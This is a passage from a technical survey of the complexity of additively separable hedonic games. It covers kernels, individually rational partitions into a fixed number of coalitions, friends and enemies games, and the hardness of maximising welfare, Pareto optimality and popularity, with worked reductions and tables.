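When all edges have weight 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can also shrink a large game to a kernel, an equivalent game whose size depends only on the parameters. Fioravantes and colleagues find one with O(v²μ) players. At most vμ players can share coalitions with cover players, so if a cover player has at least vμ + μ neighbours outside the cover, at least μ of them are not with any cover player. She could form a full coalition with μ − 1 of these, and no coalition could give her more edges. The algorithm therefore reserves up to vμ + μ neighbours outside the cover for each cover player, without reserving anyone twice, and deletes the unreserved players outside the cover. With three cover players and coalitions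 of at most four, at most 48 other players remain, however large the original game was.

This argument fails if edges have different weights, because the player the algorithm deletes might be worth more to x than any of the others. In the weighted case, there is no kernel of size polynomial in v and μ unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Individual rationality with a fixed number of coalitions

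An upper limit on size does not make individual rationality (IR) any harder, since everyone can still be alone. But a banquet may have exactly k tables, each with a minimum and maximum number of guests. A player who would rather be alone would then rather not attend, since she cannot have a table to herself. Fioravantes and colleagues (2026) ask when players can be divided into k nonempty coalitions, with or without size limits, so that every player has a utility of at least zero. The answer is the same if players average their values instead of adding them, because dividing by the size of a coalition does not change the sign of a utility.

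The problem is NP-complete even for k = 2 in symmetric games with vertex cover number 4, by reduction from a version of Partition. For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 4, which add up to 18, the game has a player for each number and four more players, x, y, x' and y'. Players x and y value each other at −9, as do x' and y'. Any other two of these four value each other at −27. Each number's player and each of these four players value each other at that number.

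The number players are worth only 18 in total, so x and y cannot be with x' or y'. Since there are just two coalitions, x must be with y, and x' with y'. Each pair needs number players worth at least 9 to make up for the −9. The total is 18, so each group of numbers must add up to exactly 9, as 3 + 6 and 5 + 4 do. With three coalitions, a stable partition would be easy to find, because x and y could each be alone, and x' and y' would each have utility 18 − 9 = 9 with everyone else.

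More generally, many coalitions are easier to form than few. If k is larger than the vertex cover number v (and at most n), we can put each player in the vertex cover in a coalition alone and divide the others in any way, since they are indifferent to one another. A solution also exists if k is larger than the treewidth t, because the underlying graph can be coloured with at most t + 1 colours so that neighbours always differ. Each colour gives a coalition of players who are indifferent to one another, and we can split these coalitions until there are k. Size limits can rule out both solutions.

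| Restriction | Only k fixed | With size limits too |
|---|---|---|
| v, values of any size | NP-complete at v = 4 | NP-complete at v = 4 |
| v, values polynomial in n | XP, W[1]-hard | XP, W[1]-hard |
| v and W | FPT | FPT if k is also a parameter |
| Tree-depth, values −1, 0 and 1 | W[1]-hard for k = 2 | W[1]-hard for k = 2 |
| t, values −1, 0 and 1 | XP | XP if k is also a parameter |

If the ETH holds, no algorithm solves the case in the second row in time n^(o(v)). On complete graphs, the problem is NP-complete for k = 2 even with only six different values, all of them polynomial in n.

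### Individual rationality among friends and enemies

Schierreich and Schlotter study the same question for games with friends, enemies and neutral players. In an enemy-oriented game, a partition is individually rational exactly when nobody is with an enemy. Forming k such coalitions means colouring the enemy graph with k colours so that enemies get different colours. For k = 3, deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete even if everyone has four enemies.

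For k = 2, the problem is easy, even with size limits. Each connected component of the graph has at most one colouring with two colours, apart from swapping them. An algorithm can therefore go through the components and list every possible size of the first coalition, as in the method for Partition with small numbers.

In a friend-oriented game, a player is content if she has at least one friend or no enemies in her coalition. Under this condition, the case k = 2 is NP-complete, even if all relationships are mutual. The reduction is from a version of 3-SAT without negations, in which every clause must contain both a true and a false variable. Two guards are enemies and have no friends, so they must be in different coalitions. Each clause has two players, who are enemies of different guards and so must also be in different coalitions. Each clause player also has an enemy from another clause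 in her coalition, so she needs a friend there. Her only friends are the players for the three variables in her clause. Both coalitions must therefore contain at least one of these three, and each variable's truth value is determined by which coalition its player is in.

If every coalition has at most two members, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by looking for a matching of the right size, because a pair is acceptable exactly when neither member is an enemy of the other. The problem is NP-complete when every coalition must have exactly three members.

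When only the number of coalitions is fixed, much depends on whether friendship and enmity are mutual:

| Restriction on the players | Mutual relationships | One-sided relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has enemies has a friend | always possible | NP-complete |
| Nobody has more than one enemy | polynomial | NP-complete |
| One player is involved in every enmity | polynomial | polynomial |
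| Two players cover all enmities | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Four players cover all enmities | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The first row has a short proof when relationships are mutual. We first group players who are connected by a chain of friendships, so everyone has a friend or no enemies. If this gives more than k coalitions, we merge some of them. If it gives fewer, we choose a tree of friendships that connects the players in one coalition, and move a player at the end of a branch into a coalition alone. Each of the others still has a friend in the tree, unless only one player remains. We repeat this split until there are k coalitions.

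This argument fails when friendships are one-sided, because a player who leaves may be somebody else's only friend. Schierreich and Schlotter's hardness proof uses long directed cycles in which each player's only friend is the next one, so each cycle has to stay together. When relationships are mutual, the problem is already NP-hard with two players who have enemies but no friends, and its complexity with exactly one such player is open.

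With only k fixed, the friend-oriented problem is FPT with the treewidth of the combined graph of friends and enemies as the parameter. For general games with values −1, 0 and 1, the problem is W[1]-hard even with tree-depth as the parameter. The general problem is harder because an algorithm must track each player's utility so far, which can take many values. In a friend-oriented game, it only needs to track whether the player's coalition so far contains a friend, enemies but no friends, or neither. If all coalitions must have nearly equal sizes, the algorithm must also count their members, and the problem becomes W[1]-hard even with both t and k as parameters.

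### Conditions on a coalition's total

Another way to define acceptable coalitions is to set a minimum for each coalition's total utility. Gaikwad, Pokorný and Valla (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Edge-Constrained Graph Partitioning*, divide the vertices of a graph into r parts that must each contain at least γ edges. In a symmetric game with values 0 and 1, this means the members of each coalition have a total utility of at least 2γ.

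For γ = 1, such a partition exists exactly when the graph has r edges that share no endpoints, which a matching algorithm can check. For γ = 2, the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses triangle-free graphs and sets r = n/3, so every part must be a path of three vertices. If r and γ are both small, Gaikwad and colleagues can shrink the graph to an equivalent one with O(rγ²) vertices.

They also allow negative edges and require each part to have at least γ more positive edges than negative ones. With values +1 and −1 and γ = 0, this is a weaker condition than individual rationality, because positive edges between other members can outweigh one member's negative utility. For example, if a, b and c are mutual friends and d's only edge is to an enemy, a, then the coalition of all four meets the condition with three positive edges and one negative one, although d has utility −1. Even under this weaker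 condition, the problem with parts of equal size is W[1]-hard when tree-depth and r are both parameters.

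## How hard is it to find the partitions with the highest welfare or the most support?

Finding a best partition is NP-hard or harder under most definitions of "best". On graphs of small treewidth, an algorithm can quickly maximise the players' total utility, but maximising the utility of the worst-off player remains hard. Deciding whether there is a partition that loses no majority vote against another is as hard as deciding whether a core-stable partition exists.

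Stability depends on whether players would move if they could. A teacher who assigns the groups herself may care more about how well off the students are, or whether most of them would vote for a different arrangement.

### Comparing the criteria on one game

- Utilitarian welfare, or total welfare, is the sum of all players' utilities.
- Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off player.
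- Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the utilities, that is, the n-th root of their product. It makes sense only if nobody has negative utility.
- A partition is Pareto optimal if no other partition makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- A partition is envy-free if no player would gain by taking the place of someone in another coalition.
- A partition is popular if it loses no vote against another partition. Each player votes for the partition that gives her more utility and abstains if they give her the same. A strongly popular partition wins every such vote.

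Nash welfare is unrelated to Nash stability. Pagano and Schlenga (2026) were the first to study it for these games, in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*. One advantage of Nash welfare is that a player gains no influence by multiplying all her values by the same positive number. If she doubles them, the Nash welfare of every partition grows by the same factor.

One symmetric game has four players, a, b, c and d, with values ab = 0, ac = 3, ad = 2, bc = 9, bd = 3 and cd = −20.

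| Partition | Utilities of a, b, c, d | Total | Lowest | Nash welfare | Envy-free? | Popular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c},{d} | 3, 9, 12, 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| {a,c},{b,d} | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | no | no |
| {a,d},{b,c} | 2, 9, 9, 2 | 22 | 2 | 4.24 | no | no |
| Everyone alone | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Everyone together | 5, 12, −8, −15 | −6 | −15 | undefined | yes | yes |

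The first three partitions each maximise a different kind of welfare. The last one is popular although its total is negative, because votes do not measure how much a player gains or loses. Players a and b are already with everyone they like, so c and d can at best tie the vote. The partition {a,b,c},{d} wins 2–1 against each of the two pairings but only ties with the partition that puts everyone together, so this game has no strongly popular partition. Every partition in the table is Pareto optimal except the one that leaves everyone alone.

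### Total welfare and the worst-off player on sparse graphs

Hanaka and colleagues prove that maximising total welfare is strongly NP-hard even in symmetric games whose graph becomes planar after we delete three vertices. They reduce from the problem of colouring a planar graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. Every edge of that graph gets the value −1. Three supernodes force the players into exactly three coalitions, much as two supernodes do in Gairing and Savani's proof. Total welfare is then highest when as few of the graph's edges as possible lie inside coalitions, and it reaches a certain value exactly when the graph has such a colouring.

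If the treewidth is small, the algorithm from the third section finds the highest total quickly, however large the values are. But maximising the lowest utility is weakly NP-hard even in symmetric games of treewidth 2. The proof is a reduction from Partition, with numbers that add up to 2T:

- Two central players, x and y, dislike each other so much that they cannot be together.
- Each number a has a number player and two companions. The number player and each central player value each other at a.
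- The number player and each companion value each other at (T − a)/2, and the two companions value each other at (T + a)/2.

Suppose every player must have utility at least T. A companion gets exactly T if she is with both the number player and the other companion, and less otherwise, so these three must stay together. The number player gets T − a from her companions, so she must be with x or y to get the remaining a. The central players also need at least T each, and the numbers add up to only 2T, so each central player must get exactly T. A partition in which everyone has at least T therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

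The same game shows why an algorithm must keep more partial partitions to maximise the lowest utility than to maximise the total. Let the numbers be 3, 5, 6 and 4, so T = 9, and suppose the algorithm has placed the players for 3 and 5. The central players x and y can now have utilities of 8 and 0, 5 and 3, 3 and 5, or 0 and 8. The total is the same in all four cases, so an algorithm that maximises it needs to keep only one. For the lowest utility, which one to keep depends on the remaining numbers. Starting from 5 and 3, adding 4 to x and 6 to y gives both of them 9, whereas the best result starting from 8 and 0 is 8 and 10.

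Hanaka and colleagues therefore store an entry for every combination of utilities that the players in a bag can have so far. Each entry records the highest possible minimum utility among the players who have already left the bag. This takes time (tS)^(O(t))·n, where S is the largest sum of absolute values that any player gives. For fixed t, the algorithm is fast if the values are small. Without a restriction on the graph, the problem is strongly NP-hard even in symmetric games.

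On a tree, an algorithm can test whether everyone can have at least a given utility by removing one leaf at a time. If a leaf agent reaches the target only with her neighbour, the algorithm merges the two and adds the neighbour's value for the leaf to the neighbour's utility. If she reaches it only without her neighbour, the algorithm separates them. If both work, it chooses the option that is better for the neighbour, and if neither works, the target is impossible. A binary search over targets then finds the highest achievable one in O(n log W) steps.

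The problem is even easier on symmetric trees. Grouping the players connected by positive edges gives a core stable partition that also maximises every player's utility at once. This partition is therefore best by all the criteria above, except that it may tie with others in a vote.

### Combining envy-freeness or Pareto optimality with other goals

An envy-free partition is trivial to find, because if everyone is alone, nobody can gain by taking another player's place. Finding the envy-free partition with the highest total welfare is weakly NP-hard, even in symmetric games with vertex cover number 2. In the proof by Hanaka and colleagues, two central players again cannot be together, and each number in a Partition instance has a player whom both of them value at that number. Total welfare is highest when every number player joins one of the central players. A central player whose numbers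 have the smaller sum envies the other, so of these partitions, only an even split is envy-free.

Envy-freeness can also conflict with stability. In *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) give a symmetric game in which players 1 and 2 value each other at 3, as do players 1 and 3, but players 2 and 3 value each other at −7. In any Nash-stable partition, player 1 is with either player 2 or player 3, and the one left out envies the other. Deciding whether a symmetric game has a partition that is both envy-free and Nash stable is NP-complete. Deciding whether a game has a partition that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

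A Pareto optimal partition is often easier to find than to recognise. If no value is zero, Aziz and colleagues find one with a method called serial dictatorship, which picks any player, puts her with all the remaining players she likes, removes this coalition and repeats. Each picked player has exactly one favourite coalition among the players who remain, so any other partition makes at least one picked player worse off. With zero values, a picked player may have several equally good favourite coalitions, and choosing the wrong one can hurt others unnecessarily.

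Checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even in symmetric games without zero values. The proof is a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. The game has three players, w, x and y, for each triple and one player for each element. In the given partition, each triple's x and y are together and value each other at 3, its w is alone, and all the element players are together, each with utility 1.

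Player y can leave x without losing only if all three element players for her triple join her, each worth 1 to her. Player x then joins w, who is also worth 3 to her. The three element players gain slightly by joining y, but the players they leave behind lose. Everyone can avoid a loss only if all the element players leave in such groups of three, which means their triples form an exact cover.

A partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational always exists, because we can start with everyone alone and keep making changes that benefit someone and harm nobody until none remain. But Aziz and colleagues show that finding one is weakly NP-hard, and Bullinger (2020), in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, proves that it is NP-hard even in symmetric games. Serial dictatorship may not give an individually rational partition, because a dictator may take players who dislike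 her. Pareto optimality implies CIS, since a CIS move benefits the mover and harms nobody. But a partition that is both CIS and individually rational need not be Pareto optimal, so these results do not settle whether such a partition is hard to find.

### How close an algorithm can get

If the best partition is hard to find, we might accept one whose welfare is within some factor of the highest possible. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) show in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that this can be hard too. In symmetric games with values −v, 0 and 1, for any fixed v ≥ 1, approximating the highest total welfare within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε > 0. A maximum-weight matching achieves a factor of n, and no efficient algorithm can do much better in general unless P = NP.

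The proof turns a graph into a game by adding a player z whom everyone likes. Players for adjacent vertices are indifferent to each other, and those for non-adjacent vertices value each other at −v. If z's coalition contains two players who dislike each other, removing one of them loses the value of her tie to z but never lowers total welfare. The highest total welfare therefore corresponds to a largest clique, whose size is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε).

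If the values in a game sum to at least zero, a randomised algorithm approximates the highest welfare within a factor of O(log n). Allowing only two coalitions loses at most a factor of 2, and a known clustering algorithm gives O(log n) for two coalitions. To prove the first claim, suppose we merge the coalitions of the best partition into two by tossing a coin for each. Players who were together stay together, and any other two players end up together with probability 1/2. The expected welfare is therefore half the best welfare plus half the sum of all values, which is at least half the best welfare because the sum is not negative.

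Random games can also be easier. In an enemy-oriented game where any two players are enemies with a fixed probability, greedily forming cliques approximates the maximum welfare to within a constant factor. Bullinger and colleagues leave open how well an algorithm can approximate the maximum welfare in symmetric games with values +1 and −1.

*Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2025) studies how to maximize the utility of the worst-off player. In an enemy-oriented game, the best partition again consists of cliques of mutual friends, so the task is to make the smallest clique as large as possible. An algorithm can quickly decide whether the players can be divided into pairs and triangles of mutual friends. If they can, this division gives everyone utility at least 1, and nobody can have more than n − 1 in any partition. If they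 cannot, every partition into cliques leaves someone alone, so the best egalitarian and Nash welfare are both 0. The algorithm therefore approximates both kinds of welfare within a factor of n − 1.

In a friend-oriented game, putting all players in one coalition often works well. With 100 players, a friend is worth 100 and an enemy −1, so a player with two friends gets 200 − 97 = 103 out of a possible 200. A player with only one friend gets 100 − 98 = 2 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is much weaker for games with such players.

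| Welfare | Games | Factor an algorithm achieves | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Enemy-oriented | n | NP-hard within n^(1−ε) |
| Total | Sum of all values at least zero | O(log n), randomised | NP-hard to maximise |
| Egalitarian | Enemy-oriented | n − 1 | NP-hard within n^(1−ε) |
| Egalitarian | Friend-oriented | just under 2 if everyone has two friends or friendships are mutual, otherwise n/2 | NP-hard to maximise |
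| Nash | Enemy-oriented | n − 1 | NP-hard to maximise |
| Nash | Friend-oriented, mutual friendships | 2n | open |

A randomised algorithm can achieve a factor just under 2 for egalitarian welfare in all friend-oriented games. For Nash welfare in general games, Pagano and Schlenga prove that getting within a factor of 1.0000759 is NP-hard, even if the only values are 0, 1, 2 and one large negative number. There is a wide gap between this factor and those the known algorithms achieve.

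Even a poor approximation of Nash welfare can guarantee some stability. If the highest Nash welfare of a symmetric game is positive, any partition within a finite factor of it gives everyone positive utility. Each player then shares a coalition with a friend who would veto her leaving, so the partition is contractually Nash stable. But it may not be individually stable. The partition {a,d},{b,c} has the highest Nash welfare in the four-player game, but a would rather join b and c, who would let her in.

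### Surviving a vote against every other partition

A game may have no popular partition. *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Gilboa, 2024) shows this with a symmetric game with players t₁, t₂, t₃, b₁ and b₂. Each t player and b₁ value each other at 1, each t player and b₂ value each other at 2, and all other values are −7. In any coalition of three or more, most members would rather be alone, so a popular partition cannot contain a coalition larger than a pair.

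Suppose t₁ is with b₁, t₂ is with b₂ and t₃ is alone. A majority of the players who are not indifferent prefers to put t₁ with b₂ and t₃ with b₁, leaving t₂ alone. Players t₁ and t₃ gain, t₂ loses, and b₁ and b₂ are indifferent. The same kind of change then wins the next vote, and after three votes the players are back in the original partition.

A lottery over partitions can avoid such cycles. *Finding and Recognizing Popular Coalition Structures* (Brandt and Bullinger, 2022) studies mixed popular partitions, which are lotteries that lose no vote on average. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games guarantees that one always exists, but finding one is NP-hard even in symmetric games.

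Bullinger and Gilboa prove that deciding whether a popular partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They reduce from ∃∀-SAT, with a formula that is true if at least one clause has three true literals. Two groups of equal size, T₁ and T₂, replace t₁ and t₂, and players for the literals and the m clauses replace t₃. In the intended partition, b₁ is with T₁ and b₂ is with T₂. The clause players share a coalition with m − 1 companions, and the partners of the literal players determine the values of the x-variables.

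A rival partition moves b₁ into a new coalition with all the clause players and one literal player for each variable, and moves b₂ to T₁. The votes of T₁ and T₂ cancel out, as do those of the literal players and the partners they leave behind. The m clause players can outvote their m − 1 former companions only if every clause player gains. A clause player gains only if at least one literal of her clause is missing from the new coalition. The rival partition therefore wins the vote exactly when the y-literals in the new coalition make the formula false. So a popular partition exists exactly when some setting of x makes the formula true for every y.

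Checking whether a partition is popular is coNP-complete. As with core stability, there are exponentially many possible challenges to rule out. Given a rival partition, we can count the votes quickly, but finding one that wins may be hard.

Neither popularity nor core stability implies the other. In the four-player game, putting everyone together is popular but not core stable, because c and d would each rather be alone. In the five-player game, {t₁,b₁},{t₂,b₂},{t₃} is core stable, because b₁ and b₂ cannot gain by changing partners, but it loses a vote against another partition and so is not popular.

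Strong popularity is probably easier to decide. Two partitions cannot each beat the other in a vote, so a game has at most one strongly popular partition. Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, proves that deciding whether one exists is complete for the class PCW ("polynomial Condorcet winner"). In the problem that defines this class, each voter is a Boolean circuit that scores every string of n bits, and the question is whether some string wins a majority vote against every other.

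In Gilboa's reduction, more than half of the players want to be in one main coalition. Every input bit and every gate of a circuit has one player for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The player for the correct value joins the main coalition, and the other has an equally good alternative elsewhere, so only the players who represent the voters care which string the partition encodes. They value the players for the output bits at powers of two, so their utilities rank the strings exactly as the circuits do.

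PCW contains both NP and coNP, but a randomised algorithm that can call a solver for NP problems can solve any problem in PCW without error in expected polynomial time. Deciding whether a popular partition exists probably takes exponentially many such calls, and Peters expects the same for core stability.

Gilboa shows that strong popularity is easy to decide if no value is negative. Putting everyone in one coalition gives all players their highest possible utility, so no other partition can be strongly popular. If the graph of positive values is connected, any other partition separates someone from a player she likes, so she votes against it and nobody votes for it. If the graph is not connected, splitting the players into its connected components changes nobody's utility, so the vote is a tie and no partition is strongly popular.
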